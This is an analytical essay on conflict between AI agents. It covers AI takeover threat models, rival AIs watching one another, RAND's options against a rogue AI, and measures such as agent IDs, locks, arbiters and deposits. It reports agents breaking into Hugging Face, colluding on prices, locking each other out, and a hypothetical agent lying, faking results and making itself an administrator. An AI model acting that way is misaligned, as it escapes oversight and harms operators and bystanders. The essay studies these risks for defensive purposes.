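Other specialists thought the danger was real even if a complete takeover was unrealistic. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, which also sells security services, said agents could already cause billions of dollars of damage and would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti said thousands of agents making merely good enough decisions could be very disruptive.

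Dhamani and Madduluri could both be right. The internet is so varied that no single exploit works on all of it, but that variety helps much less if thousands of organisations install updates from the same supplier. CrowdStrike's file crashed fewer than 1% of the world's Windows machines but grounded flights on several continents. So the takeover Amodei describes looks unlikely by September 2027, but agents could do much of the damage without one.

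Agents may already have attacked a supplier of this kind. A Chinese technology column, DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), mentions an investigation that blamed OpenAI's agents for an attack in May on RubyGems, a public repository for code in the Ruby programming language. RubyGems had not confirmed this when the column appeared.

A coalition that controlled much of the internet would, like any single system in control, have reason to keep it running, so the five kinds of damage would come mainly from the coalition's spread and from people's attempts to remove it. But if open-weight models stay about half a year behind the leading models, other operators could build a similar coalition within a year of the first and try to take its machines.

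### The outages of November 2026

If agents started damaging the internet, people might not recognise it. A run of failures in November 2026 was a fair test of how well they can tell. The table combines accounts of these failures from Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*, KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* and PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment*.

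| November | What failed | Effect | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 (accounts differ) | Microsoft 365 | Email and office software disrupted worldwide for nearly 24 hours | Hidden defect in a network fix, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 | US air traffic control network | No take-offs for about four hours, and about 9,200 flights cancelled that day | Router replacement, and old equipment that became overloaded |
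| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed payments | Software bug |
| 17 | Apple | App Store and Apple Music interrupted | Internal update |
| 17 | Marriott | Problems signing in to its website and app | Technical issue |
| 17 | The NSA's classified network | Offline | Scheduled maintenance |

United Airlines and the payroll software company Workday also had failures that week.

The US government and the companies found no evidence that the outages came from a cyberattack or had a common cause. A cyberattack did hit an unclassified CIA system at about the same time, but no public evidence connects it to the outages. In a crisis, an unrelated attack like that could easily mislead investigators.

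AI does seem to have contributed to one of the failures, though not by attacking anything. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and the authorities had urged everyone to update. Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on this patching, because some systems hadn't come back up properly afterwards. That fits the NSA's own explanation of maintenance, which can include patching.

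Clayton went further and attributed the outages in general to organisations patching and upgrading old systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). That explanation is too simple if it refers to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. Microsoft had introduced its defect in July, months before the PHP alert, and said that AI had not caused its outage. The defect did no obvious harm until November, when it left more than 80% of the servers that handle incoming connections to Microsoft 365 unresponsive.

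Several experts doubted that so many failures could be a coincidence. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind the failures, but wouldn't rule it out.

Marlin's argument depends on how often big outages normally happen. If they occur independently and average one a week, a week with six or more should happen about once every 32 years. If they average two a week, such a week should happen nearly once a year. Nobody has agreed on what counts as a big outage, so either average could be right. Journalists also look harder for outages once they have a story about them. A sign-in problem at Marriott would hardly have made the national news in a quiet month.

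Investigators had an easier job in November than they would have in a fight between agents. Each organisation could examine its own systems, and most named a cause within days. An agent that wanted to stay hidden could break a router's settings in a way that looked like an engineer's mistake, or delay the damage for months, as Microsoft's defect did by accident. A report of "no evidence of a cyberattack" would then offer little reassurance, especially in the first few days.

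Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, asked in the Los Angeles Times how much easier a deliberate attack would be if a tiny human error can break these systems. But the engineers who made the errors already had permission to change the systems, while an attacker has to get that access first, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

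## Whether rival AI systems protect people or add to the damage

If an agent got that kind of access, people would probably need other AI systems to detect and remove it in time. Some writers go further and argue that a world with several competing AI systems is safer than one with a single system, because the systems can watch, expose and resist one another. Critics reply that the defending systems might change sides, or wreck the internet while protecting it.

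### Why several systems might be safer than one

If a single dominant AI had the wrong goals, nobody would be left to stop it. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that its developers would therefore have to get its goals exactly right the first time. With several systems, one can fail while the others carry on.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each powerful AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If a large number of AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people might also gain some influence over the rest, as small countries do by joining coalitions.

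How much this helps depends on how many allies people need. Suppose 20 AIs survive, and each has an independent 10% chance of being aligned.

| Aligned AIs that people need | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

People are better off with several AIs than with a single one if four allies are enough, but worse off if they need five. The difference is larger when there are more AIs. Out of 1,000 AIs, close to 100 would be aligned, which is almost certainly enough if people need 5% of all the AIs as allies and almost certainly too few if they need 20%.

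The table also assumes that the AIs go wrong independently, but rival companies can share a weakness. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also misbehaved in tests. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that all three companies had worked with the same Israeli start-up, which may have accidentally left the testing environment connected to the internet. If all 20 AIs had the same training flaw, having 20 would be no safer than having one.

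### AI systems that inform on one another

In the 2023 WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science fiction writer David Brin proposes having rival AI systems catch each other cheating, because he expects them to soon be too fast for people to catch. He argues that people have only ever restrained the powerful by making them compete, as courts do with lawyers and markets do with companies.

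Under Brin's plan, each capable AI would be a separate individual with a registered identity. Part of the AI, its "soul kernel", would have to stay in a specific piece of hardware. Anyone dealing with it could contact that hardware to check the AI's identity, and would refuse to do business with an AI that failed the check. A weaker AI would need a registered one to vouch for it. AIs that exposed wrongdoing by others would earn rewards, such as more memory or processing power.

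This would improve on the signatures that OpenAI's agents invented, because a soul kernel would give investigators an actual machine to look for. But refusing to do business only hurts AIs that want to trade, and an agent that steals its computing power, as the one Symantec captured was supposed to, would lose much less.

The rewards are a bigger problem, because if an AI gains processing power by denouncing a rival, it has a reason to frame one. False accusations then become another way to attack, and Brin doesn't try to design the courts that would have to judge them. Brin wants the AIs to have "relatively equal competitive strength", but the rewards would make the most successful informers stronger than the rest.

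Brin argues that powerful AIs would accept such a system because it would be in their interest. In *contemplating artificial intelligence*, Brin (2026) repeats the hope that they will choose open competition because it creates far more wealth than rule from the top. That might persuade an AI that expects to remain one of many, but an AI that expects to beat all the others has less reason to care.

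### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a blunter version of the argument in a 2024 interview with TIME. He wanted companies to release their models as openly as possible, so that progress would be fast and bad actors would always trail behind. He described the contest as "my good AI against your bad AI" and said that smarter, good AIs would take down any that behaved badly, as police and armies do with people.

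The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have if everyone could download the same AI. LeCun replied that many Americans can get very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. This reply is weak because the police can usually use more force than a criminal, and LeCun's plan would make it harder for defenders to keep that advantage.

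LeCun's argument depends on the good AIs being smarter than the bad ones. The best closed models are still better at hacking than the open-weight ones, which gives an advantage to defenders who can use them. But that advantage exists because the leading companies kept those models closed, while LeCun recommended open release. Open release could still favour defenders if they had much more computing power than attackers. That is probably true of large technology companies, but not of most hospitals.

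The events of 2026 haven't changed LeCun's mind. LeCun, who has since left Meta, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that he blames the Hugging Face attack on poorly isolated systems and thinks the agents did what their designers built them to do. He has a point, since better isolation would have contained the agents. That is a reason to improve isolation, but it doesn't show that good AIs will protect people when isolation fails.

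### Whether the leader would leave any rivals

The case for rivalry also assumes that the rivals survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of whether they would. The leading AI needs some time to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disables the second AI. The second AI needs some time to prepare a defence, and it starts later than the leader. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

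Suppose one AI needs 100 days to prepare an attack, and a second AI needs 50 days to prepare a defence but starts 51 days later. The defence is ready on day 101, one day after the attack. If a shortage of computing power made both take 50% longer, the attack would come on day 150 and the defence would be ready on day 126. Limiting the computing power available to AIs could therefore help the weaker one survive.

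Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect the attack time to be shorter than either the lag or the defence time, so the leader would win. They therefore prefer a world with several powers but doubt it would arise without help. Millidge thinks such a world is more likely, partly because competitors are close together and physical limits slow the growth of computing power.

The model may be too pessimistic. It assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that the two AIs can't bargain. It also assumes that the second AI has to build its defence from scratch, although its engineers could have started patching its systems long before. The leader might hold back if a failed attack would hurt it badly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a failed attack would do the leader more harm if it had more rivals, since more of them could retaliate or stop trading with it.

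### Whether the defenders would stay loyal

An AI meant to protect people could also join the attackers. OpenAI's agents, for example, joined the attack on Hugging Face one after another. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes the recent incidents as agents coordinating "toward goals nobody had specified".

Almost all of OpenAI's agents ran on the same model. People disagree about whether AIs with different owners could trust one another enough to do the same.

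Sceptics argue that a company has strong reasons to inspect its own AI closely but little reason to let a rival's AI do so. They add that whatever helps AIs trust one another also tends to help the people overseeing them. For example, if agents plot by email, a person can read the emails, or pose as an agent and ask about the plan.

Others reply that an AI much smarter than its monitoring tools could fool them. They also doubt that people would manage to unite. The Spanish conquistadors fought one another during their conquests and still won, with the help of local allies who greatly outnumbered them. Each rival AI could likewise persuade some people that the other AIs were worse.

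Dictators who fear a coup often set up several security services to watch one another. AI developers could similarly have several AI systems watch one another, but overlapping security services tend to make an army less effective. A company or state racing against rivals might reject the arrangement for that reason.

The sceptics are probably right that AIs with different owners would find it hard to organise elaborate conspiracies, at least for now. But AIs can sometimes collude without much trust. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with no private channel still matched one another's prices. Two AI guards could similarly get into the habit of not reporting each other without agreeing to it.

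About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found none that alerted a person. If each agent had independently had a 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one alert would have been 97%. Either the agents were following one another's lead or hardly any of them would have reported the attack. In both cases, having so many agents did little to make a report more likely. Agents with different owners and a reward for reporting might do better, but no one seems to have tried this on a large scale.

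### RAND's three ways to fight a rogue AI

AI systems that defend people can still harm them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty" of a long and pointless war between AIs, even if many of them were aligned. They concede that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble on a single AI.

The damage could be severe even with people directing the defence. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI spreading around the world and threatening catastrophe. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer complains that people suggest "wild options" without asking whether they would work or whether they would create as many problems as they solved.

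The least destructive option is to release specialised AI tools with little or no freedom to choose their own goals. One of the two kinds Vermeer describes is "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI was using and run useless calculations, leaving it less processing power. They would have to break into machines and rewrite themselves to keep up with the rogue's countermeasures. Ideally they would also have a kill switch, but the rogue might find and use it. Digital vermin are almost the same as the "AI weeds" that the World Economic Forum warned about in 2018, except that a government would release them deliberately.

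The other kind, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue on each machine and delete it. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue would have to scavenge for computing power. But the hunter would need to be capable enough to win and still remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible, since restrictions that keep the hunter under control might also make it lose.

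Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative and warns that they could escape control. Using them would mean a fight between AI systems over the internet's machines, with both sides breaking into other people's computers. Digital vermin would slow those computers down on purpose, whereas the Welchia worm clogged networks by accident.

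The second option is to shut down the internet so that the rogue's copies can't spread or coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

- The largest networks could withdraw the routes they announce, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. The United States would need to control almost all of these networks at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring might also undo the change.
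- The organisations that run the root servers, the top level of the domain name system, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 are American. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day.
- Workers could physically disconnect the places where networks meet, along with undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 such exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would keep working.

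Shutting down the internet to stop a rogue AI would do enormous damage, because finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial control systems all use it. Vermeer judges that attacking routing or the domain name system might be feasible for a while, but that disconnecting everything is not. None of these measures would delete the rogue AI. It might not need the domain name system, since it could use numerical addresses directly. Meanwhile, the people trying to remove it would have to organise without the internet.

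The last option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding in space produces a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and circuits below. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would create about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components in many devices, and more in long cables.

Buildings weaken the pulse, though. A windowless building with metal siding cuts it to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may well have good shielding. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 warheads to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. They couldn't all go off at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between explosions.

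The pulses might therefore leave many of the rogue AI's computers running while wrecking the electricity grid that people depend on. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that using the pulses may not be a viable option. If the authorities knew which data centres were running the rogue AI, they could cut the power to them instead.

Vermeer suggests using the options in layers, starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet to stop the rogue AI from recovering, and keeping the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. The order matters because a shutdown would cut a hunter/killer AI off from its own data centres. A shutdown or a pulse would also hit every AI defending people, so neither would be much use in a conflict where some AI systems were on humanity's side.

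### When rivalry protects people

Competing AI systems look most useful when each one defends its own operator's network. Such a defender doesn't have to break in, and it starts with the network's maps and passwords. Its mistakes mostly harm its own operator, who can switch it off. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences like these work whether the attacker is a rogue AI, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power.

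However, they don't remove an agent from machines that nobody is defending. A rogue agent could live on neglected servers even if every careful company kept it out, and the pressure to send in another agent to hunt it would grow. People will have to consider that less often if there are fewer neglected machines.

A defender also has to be roughly as capable as its attacker, or it may be useless, like the small model that locked itself out of its own machine. Equal strength helps bystanders only if it leads to a stand-off. Two AIs that each guard their own servers may leave each other alone, but a fight over somebody else's servers may last longer because they are evenly matched.

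Most of that harm falls on people outside the fight, so the operators need to be accountable for it. A company that has to pay for the damage its agent does to others has a reason to stop the agent. But an agent may have no operator to stop it, and even an accountable operator can only stop a fight it knows about.

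## Designing agents and networks to prevent conflict

Operators can prevent some fights by changing what their agents know and are allowed to do. In Anthropic's backend experiment, telling the agents about one another would not have removed their conflicting orders or their power to lock each other out. Other fights start because a service is overloaded or because neither side trusts the other to keep a deal.

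Researchers have tested some of the possible measures, mostly on agents that follow the rules.

### Knowing who else is there

Telling an agent that other agents are working on the same system makes it less likely to mistake their work for sabotage. The easiest way is to post a notice on the system that lists which agents are working there, for whom and on what. Nobody seems to have rerun the backend experiment with such a notice, but all the agents would have had from the start the information that the ones that made peace had to work out for themselves.

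A notice helps only if agents can trust it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each running copy of an agent an ID that others can check. The ID could link to a person or company that is responsible for the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it after an incident. The ID could also carry certificates, for example about which tools the agent can use or whether a person reviews its actions.

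Current practice falls well short of this. Many agents use a login that belongs to a person or another program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that this can make it impossible to tell which agent did what. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same login to the package repository, and stopped doing so only after the agents had disabled it. A Google protocol lets agents introduce themselves with "agent cards", but *AI Identity* (2026) notes that operators write the cards themselves and no outside party checks them.

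In October 2026 the US standards agency NIST published ten principles for agent identity. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal and temporary, and it should have a log it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that today's technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

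Agents also need to know who may change a particular file, account or server. The agents on OpenAI's message board invented a system of owners and HOLD notices for this, but any agent could ignore a HOLD. A record of ownership works better if the system refuses changes from anyone but the owner.

Clear ownership seems to prevent collisions, though agents may then hardly work together. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game. Agents on two older models kept making conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoning them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got their changes accepted.

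### Locks

A lock lets only one agent at a time change something. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen without one. One agent had to repair several services running a bad version of some software, while another had to prepare a test copy of one of those services. The second agent copied the service a few seconds before the first agent repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the bad copy stayed in place, ready to receive real users.

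Lyu and colleagues compared ways of preventing such mistakes on ten tasks in which agents needed the same resources. Without coordination, agents got the right result in only 13% of trials. Ordinary database locks caused deadlocks, in which agents wait for each other to release a resource, an average of 0.81 times per trial, and saved almost no time over running the agents one at a time. The researchers' method alerts an agent when another agent's change might affect its plan, and the agent then repairs only the affected steps. This method came within 5% of the accuracy of running the agents one at a time and was 1.4 times as fast.

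In *Claim Plane*, Nikolaev (2026) had agents declare what they would change before they started. On pairs of programming tasks known to clash, both tasks succeeded in 60% of runs, up from 6.7% without declarations. But the declarations overlapped so often that the system made the agents take turns in 96.7% of all runs, which is barely different from always making them take turns. A more flexible version allowed more simultaneous work, but it stopped about half the runs because an agent tried to change something outside its declaration.

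These methods help agents whose tasks are compatible. Lyu and colleagues aim for a result that the agents could have reached by working one after another. But if one agent is told to install a Rust backend and the other a TypeScript one, the second agent would wipe out the first one's work, so somebody has to decide which instruction takes priority.

### Arbitration and asking a person

A program can make that decision if the rule is simple enough. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) tested such a program, called an arbiter, on a mobile network where one agent set capacity quotas and another kept trying to shrink the total capacity. The arbiter reduced the swings in one of the quotas from 10.4 units to 1.4. It rejected 548 proposals over five runs, 98% of them because the quotas would have added up to more than the capacity. It nearly always ruled against the agent trying to save capacity, which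 is fine if the network's owner cares more about service than savings.

A calculation can't settle whether a company's server should run Rust. An agent whose orders conflict with another agent's should stop, leave the server as it was and ask the server's owner what to do. In the backend experiment, the agents that asked for a human did so only after the sabotage had begun.

Chan and colleagues recommend "oversight layers" that flag a risky action and let a person or a trusted program step in before it happens. In OpenAI's version, a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions. OpenAI tried this on records of the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The result is encouraging, but the agents in old records can't adapt to being watched. People may also start ignoring the warnings if there are too many.

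Agents from different companies have no shared authority to settle their disputes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that companies agree beforehand on how to settle them, because otherwise each can insist that its own agent acted correctly while the damage goes unrepaired. The American Arbitration Association has introduced a Legal Context Protocol, which lets agents look up the terms, law and dispute procedure that apply to a transaction, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. There seems to be no evidence yet on whether the protocol prevents disputes. It is meant for agents doing business with each other, so it offers little help when a stranger breaks into an agent's server.

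### Quotas

Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second, and ten agents each send it 30 a second, the rate at which agents polled the flooded job queue in Anthropic's laboratory. The service receives three times as many requests as it can handle. If it accepts at most ten a second from each agent, every agent gets a share without having to reach an agreement with the others.

An operator can cheat by registering more agents. If ten operators have one agent each and one of them adds 90 more, a service that divides its capacity equally among agents will give that operator 91% of it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) finds that no current standard prevents one operator from posing as many operators, and suggests that each identity might need a deposit or a statement from its operator. A quota for each operator would be fairer than one for each agent, but the service would have to know which operator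 each agent belongs to.

Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents and people, so that a service could close the agent channel during a worm outbreak while people kept using theirs. Agents could still use the human channel, so the service would have to make the agent channel faster or easier to use.

Websites have capped request rates for years, but nobody seems to have published a test in which rival AI agents tried to get around the caps. Caps also do little against a deliberate flood from hijacked machines, because the traffic can fill the network links before the service can reject it.

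### Signed promises and deposits

A digital signature can prove that an agent made a promise, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep it. A deposit might provide that reason. In the earlier example, two rivals could split a prize 0.6 to 0.4, but either would gain 0.05 by striking first. If each leaves a deposit of 0.1 with a third party and forfeits it by attacking, striking first leaves the attacker 0.05 worse off than keeping the deal, so both keep it.

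The third party has to know who attacked, though. If it can identify the attacker only 40% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.04, and attacking is worthwhile again. If the victim received the forfeited deposit, each side would also have a reason to frame the other.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of encouraging cooperation on six models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models played four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player can gain by cheating. In the table, 0% is what the models would earn if everyone cheated, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

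| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of their past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that chooses for the players who sign up | 70% |
| Contracts that make players pay each other, depending on what they do | 80% |

This is the best evidence that commitment tools work on mixed groups of agents. The weak result for reputation counts against plans like David Brin's, which rely on agents refusing to deal with known cheats.

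Enforcement was easy in the games because the contracts paid out automatically and everyone's moves were known. On a real network, somebody has to establish what happened. Chan and colleagues note that contracts written as software can act only on facts they can check digitally. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes an escrow system for agents' purchases, which holds back payment and sets out when customers can make claims. The same idea could cover damage to a shared server, but only among agents whose operators had paid in.

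Hammond and colleagues also list limits on agents' power to commit themselves among the directions worth studying, perhaps because binding promises strengthen threats too.

### Two agents on one server

Suppose a company's website runs on a Python backend. One team tells agent R to replace it with a Rust version, and another team tells agent T to replace it with a TypeScript version. Both agents have administrator rights, and neither knows about the other. Without any of the measures above, it could go like this:

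1. R installs the Rust version.
2. T installs the TypeScript version over it.
3. R finds its work gone, assumes sabotage and writes a script that stops the TypeScript version whenever it starts.
4. T disables R's account. R's script keeps running, so the website stays down.

With the measures in place, it could go like this instead:

1. Both agents sign in with their own IDs, and each can see the other's task. Neither takes the other for an intruder, but their orders still conflict.
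2. Neither agent has administrator rights. To replace the backend, an agent has to ask a program for a lock. R asks first.
3. The program sees that T wants to replace the same backend with something else. It refuses both agents and asks the backend's registered owner, the head of engineering. The Python version keeps running.
4. The head of engineering chooses Rust and cancels T's order. R gets the lock for an hour, installs its version and keeps a copy of the old one.

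The third step, refusing both requests, matters most because it works even if neither agent backs down, as long as they can't get administrator rights some other way. Knowing about each other might be enough for two considerate agents, and a lock alone would only make them overwrite each other in turn. No one seems to have tested the whole combination. It also takes time, especially if the head of engineering is away.

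A dishonest T could still describe its job as a routine security update, so that the program detected no conflict. It could keep filing objections so that R never got the lock, or send the head of engineering fake test results that made Rust look slow. It could also search for a flaw in the lock program and make itself an administrator, as OpenAI's agents did with the package repository. Signed requests would help investigators prove afterwards that T had lied, and the saved copy would let them restore the backend, but they couldn't retrieve any customer data that T had sent elsewhere.

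R might believe T's lies as well. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

### Training agents to settle

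If an agent's training score depends only on finishing its task, it can get a full score by locking out a rival but gets nothing for stopping to ask a person. Suppose finishing scores 1 and a lockout succeeds 70% of the time, so a lockout scores 0.7 on average. If developers give 0.8 for stopping to ask when two orders conflict, asking becomes the better choice. They would also have to give nothing for unnecessary questions, or the agent would learn to ask about everything.

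Hammond and colleagues recommend developing methods in which agents learn to reward one another for cooperating, and extending these methods to the most capable models. They also want developers to test models against a variety of other agents.

Training agents to cooperate may not be enough when they face competition. Without a mechanism to encourage cooperation, the newer models in Tewolde and colleagues' games almost always cheated, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. When the researchers simulated users switching to whichever model earned the most, the cooperative models disappeared. But with repeated games, mediators or contracts, the same switching led the players to at least 99% of the possible gain. A developer that trains a more considerate agent could lose customers to a ruthless competitor unless the networks its agents use also reward cooperation.

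### Testing agents from different developers together

Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for mostly testing their models in isolation, even though the models will interact with other companies' agents once deployed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* makes the same criticism of cybersecurity tests.

AI agents already encounter each other often in programming. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of about 33,600 code changes proposed by agents, of which 79% were open at the same time as another agent's change. In a sample of overlapping pairs, changes from two different kinds of agent clashed 42% of the time, compared with 20% for changes from the same kind. These clashes were overlapping edits, not attacks. Among pairs from the same 60 projects, the rates were 43% and 28%, a difference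 that could be due to chance, so it's still unclear whether agents from different developers get in each other's way more often.

Testing every combination of models would take a lot of work, because ten models make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and every update would require new tests. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) studies a shortcut in which a regulator publishes some reference agents and each developer privately tests its own agent against them.

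Two agents that pass such a test can still be unsafe with each other. Li and colleagues illustrate this with points that must stay within a certain distance of one another. If the limit is one kilometre, agents one kilometre east and one kilometre west of the reference both pass, but they are two kilometres apart. Adding more reference agents makes the test harder to pass, but also increases the range of agents that are guaranteed to be safe with every other agent that passes. With the right references, all agents that pass are safe with one another.

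So far Li and colleagues have applied the theory to braking vehicles and to route-finding in a simulated warehouse. A capable agent might also recognise the reference agents and behave well only around them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that companies test their agents together in a shared environment. This would catch more problems if competitors were willing to expose their agents to one another.

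### Objections to these measures

Identity systems mostly burden people who would have behaved anyway, because an agent running on stolen machines won't register or will use a stolen ID. Certificates may not help much either. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

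Identifying an agent can also expose the person behind it. Flanagan (2026) raises this issue in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Chan and colleagues worry that identification could expose whistleblowers who need anonymity, and that leaked records would show attackers which agents are worth targeting.

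IDs can still help if services refuse unregistered agents or give them less access, because that discourages hiding. Investigators may also be able to trace an agent that never registered. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting distinctive text where a harmful agent will read it, then asking the company that supplies the agent's model to search its records for that text. In tests, a version of this method that relied on the text's meaning still worked when the agent's owner tried to filter or reword the text. But if the agent runs an open-weight model on its owner's machine, no company has records to search.

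A central arbiter is an obvious target. If an attacker disabled the lock program in the server example, nobody could update the backend, even to fix a dangerous flaw. An attacker that took control of the program could approve its own requests. Several arbiters could vote instead. A group of four can tolerate one that is faulty or dishonest, but this protection fails if they all run the same software and an attacker finds a flaw in it. A single arbiter seems worth the risk for one company's servers, but it would be far too dangerous for the whole internet.

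Better communication also helps agents collude, as when Anthropic's agents used a private channel to fix prices. OpenAI believes its agents started improvising channels because they had been trained to cooperate through an official messaging tool. During one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing rose sharply. Operators can log messages and restrict agents to a few standard message types, such as a request for a lock or a report of a fault. This makes collusion harder, but agents can sometimes collude without exchanging messages.

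Some of these measures are useful to a company even if no one else adopts them, such as limiting its agents' permissions, putting locks and quotas on its own servers, and keeping backups to undo mistakes. Chan and colleagues point out that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. A company has little reason to pay for an identity system that mostly protects other people, at least until its competitors have to pay for one too.

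## Laws and agreements that could limit conflict

Laws can make every company pay for precautions that mostly protect other people, but most rules that apply to AI agents cover the conduct of one developer or one user. Two companies could obey all of these rules and still have agents that lock each other out of a shared server. To address the conflict directly, a rule would have to protect what the agents share or give someone the power to stop both sides.

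### Breaking in and hacking back

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, the intruder must know that the access is unauthorised. A hacker who orders agents to break into 1,200 websites is an easy case under either law. But nobody at OpenAI asked its agents to attack Hugging Face, and prosecutors can't charge an agent. Proving that the company was reckless may not be enough, because the American law punishes reckless damage only if somebody gained access on purpose.

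These laws are even harder to apply when ordinary work goes wrong. The agents in Anthropic's backend experiment all had permission to use the server they fought over. If the same thing happened at a real company, it would be hard to say who had committed a crime. The laws mostly can't be used against agents working for states either. The American act exempts lawfully authorised work by US intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and other governments seldom hand over their own hackers.

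The American law against hacking has no exception for self-defence, so a company that breaks into its attacker's server to stop an attack also commits an offence. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 but never passed, would have let victims enter an attacker's computers to identify or disrupt the attacker, provided they notified the FBI first. The ban on hacking back is one of the few existing rules that bear directly on conflict between AI systems, because it makes counterattacks illegal as well as initial attacks.

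An employee who orders a counter-attack commits a crime, but if a defending agent counter-attacks on its own initiative, perhaps nobody had the intent that the crime requires. A company might then be safer from prosecution if it never asked what its agent does when attacked. However, courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so the company could still be held responsible.

Governments can lawfully clean up other people's machines. In April 2021 a Texas court let the FBI go into hundreds of American email servers, without telling the owners first, and delete backdoors that hackers had left there. The Welchia worm had done roughly the same thing, but without a warrant, and it clogged networks. The FBI acted about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws that the hackers had used, which would be very slow in a fight between AI agents.

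### Who pays for the damage

A victim can sue without proving a crime. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, but that claim is harder to believe after the incidents of 2026.

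Bystanders have a bigger problem, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. When a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes in 2015, local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses couldn't recover the lost income by suing for negligence. An online shop would be in much the same position if it lost a day's sales because two agents had knocked out its domain name provider. Much of the harm in the scenario would be purely financial, so the companies responsible might pay for only a small part of it.

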